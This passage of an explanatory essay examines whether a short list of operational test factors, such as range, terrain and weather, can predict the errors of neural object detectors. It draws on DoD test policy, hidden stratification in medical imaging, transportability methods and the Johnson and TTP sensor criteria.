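# Whether a handful of operational factors can describe the inputs of a neural perception model

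## How operational tests describe conditions, and what a neural detector receives

A neural perception model is a program that has learned from example images to find and name objects, such as vehicles, people or runways, in what a camera or another sensor records. Armed forces, carmakers and aircraft manufacturers need to know how often such a program will miss an object. They usually test it under a short list of named conditions (range, terrain, weather, time of day and type of target). The program receives only the pixels of each image, and two images taken under the same named conditions can differ in many of their pixels. Anyone who approves the system because of such a test is assuming that the listed conditions describe the images well enough.

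The practice is most formal in military operational testing, where representative crews use a system on realistic missions, in conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Air Force, describes developmental testing as an earlier stage in which engineers check a design against its technical specifications and contract. A night sight can pass developmental testing by resolving a chart in a laboratory, but fail operational testing when a tired crew uses it from a moving vehicle in dust.

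No operational test covers every condition, because each run takes a crew, a vehicle, a target and time on a range. When planners at the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees these tests, designed a comparison of two versions of the Apache helicopter, they expected about 30 missions in one Army training rotation. Those missions would have to represent all the terrain, seasons and enemies the aircraft might meet.

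### Factors, levels and cells

DOT&E chooses those few runs using the design of experiments, the branch of statistics for deciding which conditions to test, and how often, so that an analyst can estimate the effect of each. Its terms below come from 2012 training slides in DOT&E's *Appendices to the Test Science Roadmap* (2013). A factor is a condition that planners expect to affect the outcome. A level is a value that the factor takes in the test, such as day or night. A cell is one combination of levels, such as desert, day, 2 km and tank. The response is what the testers measure in each run, such as miss distance or whether the sensor found the target.

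The Apache plan varied four factors at two levels each, for 16 cells: the version of the aircraft, drone support or none, day or night, and attack or reconnaissance. The planners held the type and skill of the opposing force constant and classed weather, pilot skill and fatigue as noise. Planners can thus deliberately leave a condition that plainly matters off the list of factors, and the process is meant to work this way. DOT&E told planners to brainstorm every condition that might matter, then decide which to vary, which to hold constant and which merely to record. A good factor has a large expected effect, and a tester can set it at reasonable cost. Range easily meets both criteria, but the pattern of scrub behind a tank does not, since nobody can set it and few people would think to record it.

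Take five factors with two levels each: terrain (desert or woodland), time (day or night), range (1 or 2 km), weather (clear or haze) and target (tank or truck). A full factorial design tests every combination, which is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 cells. If the analyst codes the two levels of each factor as −1 and +1, a formula with 32 coefficients reproduces the 32 cell averages exactly:

$$y = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \beta_{ij} x_i x_j + \dots + \beta_{12345}\, x_1 x_2 x_3 x_4 x_5$$

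The coefficients on single factors are main effects, and those on products of factors are interactions. The time-weather interaction, for example, measures how much more haze hurts performance at night than by day. Five factors give an overall average, five main effects, ten two-factor interactions, ten three-factor interactions, five four-factor interactions and one five-factor interaction.

A half fraction runs only 16 of the 32 cells, usually those in which the five codes multiply to +1. Sixteen runs cannot separate 32 coefficients, so each main effect is confounded with, or indistinguishable from, one four-factor interaction, and each two-factor interaction with one three-factor interaction. The design still works if the high-order terms are close to zero. This assumption is called the sparsity of effects. DOT&E's *Common Test Designs*, a short guide for planners, presents it as a fact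 that some of the main effects and low-order interactions dominate in most systems. On that basis, DOT&E considers fractional designs that allow for two-way interactions generally adequate. Estimating the average, the five main effects and the ten two-factor interactions uses all 16 runs, so planners can estimate chance variation only if they drop some terms or repeat some runs.

A missile example in the training slides illustrates sparsity, because two of its four factors and their interaction account for nearly all the detectable effects. Range, altitude, airspeed and missile version varied across sixteen shots. The miss distance averages 40.8 over the four shots at long range and high airspeed, and between 9 and 12 in each of the other three combinations of range and airspeed. Range, airspeed and their interaction have p-values below 0.01, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce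 effects so large. Every other term has a p-value of at least 0.13.

In the same data, the four shots at short range and low airspeed missed by 1.14 to 26.55, and neither altitude nor missile version convincingly explains that spread.

Short lists of factors have still proved useful. When the Navy retested the mine-detection sonar of Virginia-class submarines, average performance seemed to have fallen since the earlier test. DOT&E split the results by type of mine and found no significant change in the sonar's performance. The apparent decline came from a different mix of mines in the second minefield. In another DOT&E example, fitting one formula to all the runs instead of treating each cell alone narrowed the confidence intervals by 25 to 50 percent. Testers call such a formula a response surface, and it lets a few dozen runs support predictions for untested cells.

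Repeated runs in one cell are the direct way to see within-cell variation, the differences between outcomes that share every factor level. DOT&E lists this among the benefits of replication, but advises planners with tight budgets to cover more conditions instead, and never to drop a factor to make room for repeats. This advice is sound for a missile whose shots from one cell land close together, but if a system's results scatter widely within a cell, following it could leave the largest source of error the least examined.

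### What goes into the detector, and what comes out

Here, a detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label, such as "tank", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The image is a grid of numbers. A small grey image of 640 by 480 pixels has 307,200 of them, and with eight bits per pixel each can take 256 values. The number of possible images is therefore 256 to the power 307,200, which has 739,812 digits, while the five factors above distinguish 32 situations.

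The number of possible images rules out testing every one, but it doesn't settle whether a detector's errors vary with the operational factors. Almost all of those images are static that no camera will ever record. Neighboring pixels in real scenes resemble each other, and training makes a network insensitive to much of what varies. A measurement can also omit most details and still be predictive, as a thermometer reading predicts whether people will want a coat despite omitting nearly everything else about the air in a room.

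The tester sets a threshold to turn scores into hits and misses. If the threshold is 0.5 and the detector puts a box around a real tank with a score of 0.62, that counts as a hit, provided the box overlaps the tank well enough. If the same tank scores 0.48 in the next image, the tester records a miss, although the score has barely changed. A bush that scores 0.55 as a tank is a false alarm. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would remove the bush and keep the hit in the first image. Lowering it to 0.45 would detect the tank in the second image but also report more bushes as tanks. A probability of detection, the share of targets present that the detector reports, therefore means little without the threshold that produced it. The score is more informative than the hit or miss. DOT&E has long urged testers to prefer continuous measures for that reason, such as the distance at which a submarine detects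 a mine rather than whether the submarine detects the mine at all.

The word "probability" needs some care here. Once training has ended and the weights are fixed, a network is a chain of arithmetic: the same image yields the same boxes and scores, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. The National Academies make this point about most current AI models and locate the randomness in the data, which carry sensor noise, dropouts and the disorder of the environment. Two successive frames of a motionless tank are already different inputs. Write $h(x) = 1$ if the detector finds the target in image $x$ and $h(x) = 0$ if it misses. Then the probability of detection in a cell $c$ is

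$$P(\text{hit} \mid c) = \sum_x p(x \mid c)\, h(x)$$

where $p(x \mid c)$ is the chance that a scene in that cell produces image $x$. The detector contributes no chance of its own. If it finds 80 percent of tanks in the cell "desert, day, 2 km, tank", then it fails on a definite fifth of the images, weighted by how often they occur, and it will fail on the same ones tomorrow. Something in those images sets them apart, and by construction none of the named factors does, because all the images share the same levels.

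The formula also implies that the 80 percent score depends on both the detector and the images that one test site happened to supply. Another desert with the same label in the test plan can supply a different mix of images and give the same detector a different score. Radars and human gunners face versions of this problem too. The committee worries that there is no good theory of how AI models behave on noisy or corrupted data, and that their failures are often brittle and counterintuitive. An engineer who knows the physics of a radar can guess which unlisted conditions will matter, but a similar guess about a network is much less reliable.

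### From the 2009 policy to the rules for AI

Designed experiments became American defense policy in steps. In 2009 the operational test agencies of the armed services jointly endorsed the method. In October 2010 J. Michael Gilmore, then the director of DOT&E, issued guidance that test plans should contain a goal, the responses, the factors and a scheme for varying them. By 2012 DOT&E was training its officers to look for these elements in every plan they reviewed. By then the Air Force's operational test center had made sorting factors part of its planning process, and its Navy counterpart had recently added this step to its manual.

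That policy was developed around missiles, sonars and radios. In December 2024, the Department of Defense issued rules for AI in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which concentrates on supervised learning, the method used to train most image detectors, and excludes generative AI. The manual doesn't prescribe a list of factors. It gives differential, combinatorial and fuzz testing, all from software engineering, as examples of suitable scientific methods, while the general planning rules remain in a parent instruction. Testers may still use a factorial design, but the department warns that AI models commonly have "high but difficult-to-anticipate dependencies" on operating conditions, and a factor list contains only the dependencies that someone anticipated.

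The manual's requirements concern data more than test runs. Test plans must explain how the training, validation and test data relate, including how well they cover the expected operating conditions. Testers must define the operational space and give evidence and a rationale for performance across all of it. They must keep an independent test dataset that the developers never see, with some samples that resemble the training data and some that do not. They must also set criteria for when testing is adequate. The Department of Defense's two examples are a measure of how far the test data differ from the training data and a check on whether the combinations of features found in the operational environment also occur in the dataset.

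Combinatorial testing provides a way to do that check. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* proposes describing each input by its attribute values and counting how many combinations of values the data contain. The five two-level factors above form ten pairs with four combinations each, or 40 in all, and six well-chosen runs can include every one. That is fewer than 16 or 32 runs, but according to DOT&E, such designs are good at finding problems and do not support conclusions about cause and effect. The count also covers only recorded attributes, so a test could include all 40 combinations with trucks that were all the same green. The paper cautions that a dataset can contain every type of object and still cover their colors or reflectivity poorly.

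The National Academies committee treats this as a matter of completeness. A sample is sound if it is a legitimate example of what the system will receive, and a body of data is complete to the extent that its samples cover the whole input space. Soundness is easier to achieve than completeness. The committee thinks no single dataset can hold all possible scenarios, because the world is varied and keeps changing, rare events are hard to collect, and some situations have not happened yet. Simulated images and expert knowledge can fill gaps once somebody has found them, but the committee considers finding them very hard in itself. It is certain that a deployed model will meet conditions absent from its training data and behave in ways nobody anticipated.

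The strongest official doubt about generalizing from a few runs is in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises government teams working at the earlier, developmental stage. It states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because models are sensitive to small changes in input and have high-dimensional parameter spaces. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, few of which have a plain meaning. The department concludes that these properties undermine testers' ability to generalize from particular tests. A half fraction depends on that ability, because testers run 16 of the 32 cells and infer the results for the rest. The approaches the department puts first, which do not include a longer list of factors, are involving testers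 early, adding mathematical proof methods, writing requirements that a feasible test program can check, and using test results to shape the system and the way forces will use it.

Both documents were still current in mid-2026. On July 11, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official register of the Department of War (formerly Defense), listed the manual with its original date and no changes. In June, the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* listed no successor to the guidebook.

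The office behind the manual has shrunk, however. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, reports that DOT&E had 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026, while the programs it oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the office's oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 active programs on a fast-track route to the field. In August 2026 the office also removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Outsiders now have less evidence of how well factor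 lists have served in real tests.

A planner testing a detector must still list the test conditions in order to book the range and position the tanks. The manual requires a rationale for performance across the full operational space, and a list of five or six conditions can supply one only if those conditions carry enough information about the images to predict the detector's errors.

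## What it would take for a list of factors to be enough

Someone who calls a list of factors "enough" may be making any of three claims. The first is that the list predicts each outcome, so a tester who knows that the cell is desert, day, 2 km and tank could say whether the detector will find this particular tank. A weaker claim is that the test gives each cell its correct average, so a reported miss rate of 10 percent is right for the place where the test ran. The third is that the 10 percent will also hold in some other desert. Testers can often defend the average for their own range, but the official who approves the system usually needs it to hold elsewhere.

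### How much of the outcome the factors explain

Let $F$ be the factor levels of a run, $X$ the image and $Y$ the miss indicator, which is 1 if the detector misses the target and 0 if it finds it. With the network's weights and the threshold fixed, $Y$ is a function of $X$. Its variance splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}(E[Y \mid F]) + E[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid F)]$$

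$E[Y \mid F]$ is the miss rate of a cell, so $\operatorname{Var}(E[Y \mid F])$ measures how widely miss rates vary around the overall rate across cells. $E[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid F)]$ is the variation within each cell, averaged over the cells. In a cell with miss rate $m$, this variation is $m(1-m)$, which is greatest at 50 percent and zero only at 0 or 100 percent. So the factors predict every outcome only if each cell is all hits or all misses. Some extreme cells meet this condition, such as those with tanks so distant that each covers a single pixel, but the cells worth testing rarely do.

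Suppose that four equally common cells have miss rates of 5, 10, 20 and 45 percent, which average 20 percent.

| Miss rate $m$ | Squared distance from the 20% average | Within-cell variance $m(1-m)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0225 | 0.0475 |
| 10% | 0.0100 | 0.0900 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.1600 |
| 45% | 0.0625 | 0.2475 |
| Average | 0.02375 | 0.13625 |

The two averages add up to 0.16, the variance of any yes/no outcome that occurs 20 percent of the time. The factors explain 0.02375 of it, or about 15 percent, and the other 85 percent is variation within cells.

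The list is more useful than that makes it sound, because the miss rate varies ninefold between cells. A commander with 200 targets to find should expect 10 misses in the best cell and 90 in the worst. The psychologist Robert Abelson worked through the same puzzle for baseball in a 1985 paper, which Hanley (2025), a biostatistician at McGill University, republished. Abelson assumed that professional batters get a hit in 27 percent of their attempts on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points between batters. Skill then explains about a third of 1 percent of the variance in a single attempt. Even comparing 32 percent hitters with 22 percent hitters raises the share only to 1.3 percent. When Abelson asked psychologists and graduate students at Yale to guess the share, their median answer was 25 percent.

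Hanley traces the confusion to the yes/no outcome, because explained variance does not carry over well from measurements on a scale to results with only two values. Cox and Wermuth (1992), in *A Comment on the Coefficient of Determination for Binary Responses*, likewise found the share of variance explained unsuitable for judging regressions on yes/no data, even when an important relation is present. In a well-known medical case recounted in *Cautions in Interpreting Variance Explained*, aspirin roughly halved the risk of a heart attack but explained 0.11 percent of the variance. An explained share of 15 percent is therefore no evidence against a factor list.

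Abelson defended small shares only where the effect accumulates, which for a detector depends on how it is used. The difference between a good cell and a bad one accumulates over a campaign with hundreds of separate targets, but much less over successive video frames of one tank, because whatever caused a miss in one frame is usually still there in the next.

The 15 percent also doesn't identify what kind of variation remains. In the cell with a 10 percent miss rate, the within-cell variance is 0.09 whether sensor noise gives every scene the same 10 percent risk or nearly all the misses come from one kind of scene. The two cases have very different consequences once the system leaves the test range.

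### One label, several miss rates

Suppose that in the cell "desert, day, 2 km, tank" the detector misses 2 percent of tanks on bare soil and 50 percent of tanks in scrub. If a sixth of the tanks stand in scrub, the cell's miss rate is

$$\tfrac{5}{6} \times 2\% + \tfrac{1}{6} \times 50\% = 10\%$$

The rate is 2 percent in a desert without scrub and 26 percent in one where half the tanks stand in scrub. Both deserts have the same factor label, and each figure is a correct average for its desert. These rates are invented, and only experiments can show how strongly real backgrounds affect a detector, but the same arithmetic applies to any hidden variable that affects the rate.

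With a sixth of the tanks in scrub, the difference between soil and scrub accounts for 0.032 of the cell's variance of 0.09, or more than a third. If every run has its own randomly chosen position, hits and misses alone cannot reveal this, because the number of misses follows the same binomial distribution as it would under a uniform 10 percent risk, however many runs the tester adds. To find the scrub effect, the tester has to record the background, film several passes at each position to see whether the misses cluster, or look for two humps in the confidence scores.

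### Randomization

A short list can get the average right without naming scrub. Suppose that scrub covers a sixth of the places on a range where a tank could stand, and that the planner draws each run's position at random from all of them. Every run has one chance in six of a scrub background, so the expected miss rate is 10 percent, the true figure for that range, even if the planner doesn't suspect that scrub matters. The same draw accounts for shadows, tire tracks, soil color and anything else that varies from place to place, including image properties that have no name. A longer list can't offer this protection. This is the best argument for short lists, and it applies to a neural network as well as to a sonar.

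Planners can also randomize the order of the runs. JMP's *Key Principles of Experimental Design*, a guide from a maker of statistical software, recommends this, with the conditions reset after each run, to average out the effects of uncontrolled variables. If a team tests an old detector all morning and a new one all afternoon, it can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the detectors or from the height of the sun.

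NIST's *Randomized block designs*, a handbook page from the US standards institute, starts from the premise that all experiments have nuisance factors, such as the operator or the time of day. It recommends blocking, which means comparing treatments within groups of runs that share the nuisance factor. This is easy with two detectors, because a tester can run both on the same recorded images. Random order and blocking make the comparison between detectors fair, but they don't measure how often tanks stand in scrub, so the miss rate is right only if the positions are a fair sample.

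Military testers have used these methods for decades. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) found many operational tests that used randomization and fractional factorials properly, but it also found designs well behind the state of the art and no evidence of a methodical approach to planning.

Even a perfect random draw is right only on average over many repetitions of the test. With six runs in the cell, the chance that no tank stands in scrub is $(5/6)^6$, or about one in three. If none does, the tester is measuring a detector with a 2 percent miss rate. More runs shrink the error, but a plan for about 30 missions, like the Apache comparison, leaves few for each cell.

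More runs don't help with properties that the whole range shares. Its plants, soil, season and sunlight are the same or nearly the same in every run of a short test, so 200 runs sample 200 positions in a single desert. The targets may be two or three borrowed tanks, each with its own paint and wear. Testers can't randomize over tanks they don't have, or over ground that is off limits or that the vehicles can't reach. And an enemy crew doesn't choose its position at random. If it hides in scrub whenever it can, the miss rate in combat will be closer to 50 percent than to 10, even in the same desert.

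### Carrying an average to another place

Let $z$ stand for the hidden drivers, all the unlisted image properties that change the detector's errors. The miss rate in cell $c$ at site $s$ is then

$$P(\text{miss} \mid c, s) = \sum_z P(\text{miss} \mid c, z)\, P(z \mid c, s)$$

The network is the same at every site, so if $z$ includes everything relevant, $P(\text{miss} \mid c, z)$ does not change between sites, and only the mix $P(z \mid c, s)$ can. Test results therefore carry over to the place of use if the distribution of hidden drivers within each cell is the same in both. This condition is sufficient but not strictly necessary, because two different mixes can happen to give the same average miss rate, though nobody can count on that.

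Epidemiologists have formalized this for models that predict patients' outcomes. In *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021) require that the outcome, given the recorded variables, have the same distribution in the original and new populations, and that every combination of recorded variables in the new population be possible in the original one. They call a variable a "prediction error modifier" if the model's error varies with it. In these terms, a hidden driver is a prediction error modifier missing from the list.

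If a modifier is on the list, testing with a different mix of its values does little harm, because the results can be reweighted. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that recognizes 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94 percent accuracy, while a tester with the reverse mix measures 86 percent. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so either tester could reweight the results for each species and calculate an accuracy of 90.7 percent there. The Navy's testers could do the same for their mine-hunting sonar only because they had recorded the type of each mine.

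The example also shows that covering every condition is not enough to get an average right. A dataset with one image of scrub and a thousand of soil contains both backgrounds, but its average is right only for a desert with that ratio. The National Academies committee therefore asks for data that are both complete and representative of operational conditions. Wiesbrock makes the same objection to combinatorial test sets, which do not reflect how often each combination occurs.

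The mix of soil and scrub tanks in a cell would not affect the average miss rate if both kinds had the same miss rate. Wiesbrock proposes subdividing the cells until all samples within a cell are likely to have the same failure rate, and calls this standard the uniformity hypothesis. Taken literally, the standard is impossible for a fixed network, because each image is either a hit or a miss. It makes sense when applied to kinds of scenes, because each kind can produce many slightly different images. Wiesbrock admits that testers with realistic resources can hardly work out such a subdivision systematically, and recommends making the cells as fine as possible.

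Comparisons between systems can also fail to carry over to a new setting, even after a well-run randomized test. Suppose a second detector misses 8 percent of tanks on any background. It does better than the first detector on the range with one sixth scrub, where the first misses 10 percent, but worse in a desert without scrub, where the first misses 2 percent. *Transporting Experimental Results with Entropy Balancing* (2020) describes the same problem in clinical trials, where a treatment's average effect will probably change if the patient characteristics that alter it are more common or less common in the new population.

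Testers can't check the condition with data from the test range alone. In *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023) call it untestable without outcomes from the new population. They ask how badly it would have to fail before the conclusion changed. For a yes/no outcome, their method multiplies the odds of the outcome by a chosen factor. A miss rate of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9. Doubling the odds raises the miss rate to 18 percent, and tripling them raises it to 25 percent. If the requirement is a miss rate of at most 20 percent, the detector still passes with odds up to 2.25 times those in the test. The desert with half its tanks in scrub corresponds to a factor of about 3.2, so the detector would fail there. The calculation can't establish which factor is realistic, but it would show an official how much the approval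 depends on similarity between the two deserts.

Choosing that factor takes knowledge from outside the test. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) provides formulas for adjusting results from one population to another, but assumes that the analyst knows, at least qualitatively, where the two may differ. No formula can recover the 50 percent miss rate from data collected on a test range with no scrub. *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (2026) states that results carry over only within the range of conditions that the experiment covered.

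### Hidden groups in medical images

Medical imaging has the clearest evidence that unlisted properties can change a classifier's results this much. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its overall area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that it scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, was 0.87. The AUC was 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, and 0.77 for those without one. In the test set, 80 percent of the collapsed-lung cases had drains. Untreated patients most need the diagnosis, so the test set had the wrong mix of cases for the network's most important use.

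A radiologist noticed the pattern by looking through the network's errors. Nobody had listed drains as a condition beforehand, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that even a more complete list of subclasses is limited by its author's understanding. Hospitals can differ in a similar way. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) cites a study in which pneumonia detection varied between hospitals, with evidence that models could exploit hospital-specific information.

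In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) added two artificial marks to chest X-rays, bright vertical lines and a hospital tag, and made both more common in diseased cases during training. They then sorted the test results by the lines alone, as if nobody had recorded the tag. This did not reveal the much larger differences in accuracy that the tag caused. A clustering program that groups images by their visual features and the network's predictions found those differences without information about either mark.

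Results on real data are harder to interpret. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) used 223,228 chest X-rays with more than 80 recorded attributes to study a network that detects enlarged hearts. Sensitivity (the share of diseased cases that the network found) ranged from 39 to 60 percent across 17 groups based on recorded attributes, and from 10 to 98 percent across 15 groups from the clustering program. Two of the clustering program's groups were described by the same recorded attributes, mainly the presence of support devices, but their sensitivities were 39 and 15 percent.

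The method partly explains the wider range. Because the program clusters images partly by the network's predictions, it can group together images that the network classifies as diseased, and sensitivity in such a group is bound to be high. The group with 98 percent sensitivity was of this kind, and the network correctly identified only 2 percent of the healthy cases in it. It was also the only group whose AUC differed significantly from that of the other images. The contrast between 39 and 15 percent is better evidence of a hidden driver, although the figure for the smaller of the two groups has a margin of error of 18 points. Clustering can also miss problems. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that a network's internal features often suppress the irregularities that cause its failures.

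The 2026 study also provides some support for short lists. The patients' sex had only a mild influence on five of the 15 groups, and only one of the recorded ethnicities was significantly associated with any group. The strongest associations were with how the hospital had taken the picture, such as from the front or the side. A few well-chosen attributes of image acquisition therefore described the groups better than a longer list of facts about the patients. On a test range, the nearest counterparts to these attributes are the distance to the target and the camera's optics, which together determine how many pixels the target covers.

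## Range, resolution and pixels on target

The number of pixels a target covers depends on its size, its distance and the angle each camera pixel covers. Engineers measure that angle in milliradians because one milliradian spans 1 m at a distance of 1 km. A vehicle 2.3 m high spans 1.15 milliradians at 2 km, so a camera whose pixels each cover 0.1 milliradian records it 11.5 pixels high. At 4 km that camera records it 5.75 pixels high, while a camera whose pixels each cover 0.05 milliradians would record it 11.5 pixels high.

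A tester who records pixels on target can therefore use one number instead of three factors to compare runs with different lenses, ranges and vehicles. If that number also predicts a detector's errors, a short list of factors already covers much of what matters. Sensor engineers have used it since the 1950s to predict the performance of people looking at a screen, rather than that of neural detectors.

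### The Johnson criteria

The best-known rule comes from John Johnson of the US Army's night vision laboratory. In 1958 Johnson had observers look through image intensifiers, which amplify faint light, at scale models of military vehicles and at charts of parallel bars. Johnson found the finest bars that the observers could make out at the vehicle's contrast, then counted how many cycles of that pattern, each a dark bar and a bright one, would fit across the vehicle's smallest dimension. Sjaardema, Smith and Birch (2015), in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, give the counts at which half the observers succeeded:

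| Task | Cycles across the target | What the observer must tell |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.0 ± 0.25 | Something of military interest is there |
| Orientation | 1.4 ± 0.35 | Which way it faces |
| Recognition | 4.0 ± 0.8 | Its class, such as tank or truck |
| Identification | 6.4 ± 1.5 | Which member of the class it is |

A cycle needs at least two pixels, so one cycle in each direction takes four. Many users remember the rule that detection requires four pixels on target, but Sjaardema and colleagues complain that these users forget its conditions.

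In 1974 Johnson and a colleague, Lawson, added a curve for success rates other than 50 percent. Let $N$ be the number of cycles that an observer can resolve across the target, and $N_{50}$ the number that gives 50 percent success at the task. Then

$$P = \frac{r^{E}}{1+r^{E}}, \qquad r = \frac{N}{N_{50}}, \qquad E = 2.7 + 0.7\,r$$

With a constant $E$ this would be a logistic curve in the logarithm of range, a form that analysts also fit to detection tests.

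At 2 km, the 2.3 m vehicle spans 11.5 pixels, or 5.75 cycles if only the pixels limit what the observer can resolve. For recognition, $N_{50}$ is 4, so $r$ is 1.44, $E$ is 3.71 and $r^E$ is 3.84. The probability of recognition is therefore 3.84/4.84, or about 79 percent. At 4 km, the same assumption gives 2.875 cycles, $r$ is 0.72, and the probability falls to about 26 percent. For detection, where $N_{50}$ is 1, the formula gives 99 percent at 4 km, so the crew would nearly always notice the vehicle but could tell its class only about one time in four.

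The Army used this model to choose between contractors' night sights. Ratches, Vollmerhausen and Driggers (2001), in *Target Acquisition Performance Modeling of Infrared Imaging Systems*, describe how their laboratory drew a single freehand curve through the results of many field exercises and shifted it sideways for each task. The model predicted the range for a given probability to within about 20 percent. If the whole curve is off by that much, the true recognition rate at 2 km in the example could be anywhere from 62 to 89 percent. That spread is wide for an official who has to approve one system, but narrow enough to rank two cameras that differ clearly in resolution.

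Unlike a detector's probability of detection, the probability in this formula is the share of a group of observers who succeed, averaged over many kinds of target. The curve slopes gradually partly because people differ. A fixed network's curve slopes only because images at the same range differ, so there is no reason to expect the exponent 2.7 + 0.7r to fit it. The Army's observers were also told to respond only when they were very confident, which kept false alarms rare. A fair comparison would need an equally strict detector threshold.

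### What N50 has to absorb

The formula has one adjustable number, which has to account for everything that affects the observer apart from resolution. In 1983 Schmieder and Weathersby found that detection required 0.5 cycles in scenes with little clutter and 2.5 cycles in heavily cluttered ones. At 8 km, the example vehicle is just under three pixels high and spans 1.44 cycles. The curve gives a 99 percent chance of detecting it in low clutter and 15 percent in high clutter, although the range, camera and number of pixels on target are the same.

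Clutter could go on the factor list, but it is hard to measure. In ACQUIRE, a later Army model, people sorted scenes into clutter categories by eye. Backgrounds can also have counterintuitive effects. When Erickson and Hemingway showed observers vehicles in foliage and on sand in 1970, the share who found the target was roughly 20 percent higher in foliage.

Sjaardema and colleagues cite 24 infrared tests in which $N_{50}$ for detection ranged from 0.75 to 4.1 cycles, and eight visible-light tests in which it ranged from 0.72 to 11.7. The tests differed in targets, clutter, observers, time of day and many other conditions, so the spread can't be assigned to any one cause. It shows, however, that a cycle count from one test doesn't reliably predict the result of another unless the conditions are similar. As in the earlier example of the two deserts, an $N_{50}$ fitted on one test range reflects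 that range's mix of backgrounds.

Range, resolution and pixels on target leave out some information about the target itself. In a simulation with smoke, observers had a more than 30 percent better chance of detecting a tank from the side than from the front. O'Kane, Biederman and Cooper found in 1996 that the visibility of a vehicle's critical features explained differences in observers' performance better than range, target size or the atmosphere did. Ratches and colleagues note that telling a Russian T-72 from a T-62 is much harder than telling it from an American M60, yet the model represents all three tanks by an average area and an average contrast. They conclude that the model predicts performance over a variety of targets but cannot predict the chance of identifying a specific vehicle.

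People interpret these features using what they know about tanks, whereas a network learns whatever separates the labels in its training images. The same details may therefore not matter to both, and an $N_{50}$ measured on soldiers may predict a network's performance poorly.

### From one frequency to all of them

Johnson's method also describes the camera too crudely. It uses only the finest pattern an observer can resolve, assuming that a camera with a better limit also shows more contrast at every coarser level of detail. *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric* (Vollmerhausen and Jacobs, 2004) explains why this assumption fails for modern equipment. In a camera with a grid of pixels, the limit mainly reflects the spacing of the grid. Software that sharpens edges can make a vehicle easier to identify without changing the limit, and noise does more harm than the method predicts.

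The older model also has trouble with low contrast, because without a correction it allows crews to find targets with a contrast as low as 0.002. According to Ratches and colleagues, the Army's war game therefore required a contrast above 0.02.

The TTP metric adds up the visible contrast at every level of detail:

$$V = \frac{s}{R}\int \sqrt{\frac{C}{\mathrm{CTF}(\xi)}}\;d\xi$$

Here $s$ is the square root of the target's area, in meters, $R$ is the range in kilometers and $C$ is the target's contrast as it reaches the camera. The fineness of a pattern, in cycles per milliradian, is $\xi$, and $\mathrm{CTF}(\xi)$ is the threshold contrast, the lowest at which a person using that camera and display can see a pattern of that fineness. The square root contributes 2 where the target has four times the threshold contrast and 3 where it has nine times. The sum stops where the contrast falls below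 the threshold. Two cameras with the same limit can get different scores if one shows coarse detail more clearly. A curve like Johnson's, with the exponent $1.51 + 0.24\,V/V_{50}$, then converts $V/V_{50}$ into a probability.

In identification experiments with thermal and visible images, Vollmerhausen and Jacobs found the new metric accurate where Johnson's was not, including on poorly sampled, sharpened and noisy images. The new metric describes the camera better, but it still relies on $V_{50}$ to account for the scene and the target. $V_{50}$ has no standard value, and Sjaardema and colleagues note that determining it requires an experiment for each combination of system, scene and target.

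The threshold function also depends on the human eye. On a dim display, an observer may miss both the noise and the faint detail in a picture. A network reads the pixel values directly, so display brightness doesn't affect it. To use the TTP metric for a network, an engineer would have to measure a new threshold function and a new $V_{50}$, and retraining could change both.

### Ratings for satellite images

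Analysts of satellite and aerial pictures have their own scale, the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS), which dates from 1974. It runs from 0, for a picture from which an analyst can learn nothing, to 9, for one that shows objects at the scale of centimeters. The General Image Quality Equation predicts the rating from three properties of the image. Jaffe, Zelinski and Sakla (2019), in *Remote Sensor Design for Visual Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its fifth version:

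$$\text{NIIRS} = A_0 + A_1 \log_{10}\text{GSD} + A_2\left[1 - e^{A_3/\text{SNR}}\right]\log_{10}\text{RER} + A_4(\log_{10}\text{RER})^4 + \frac{A_5}{\text{SNR}}$$

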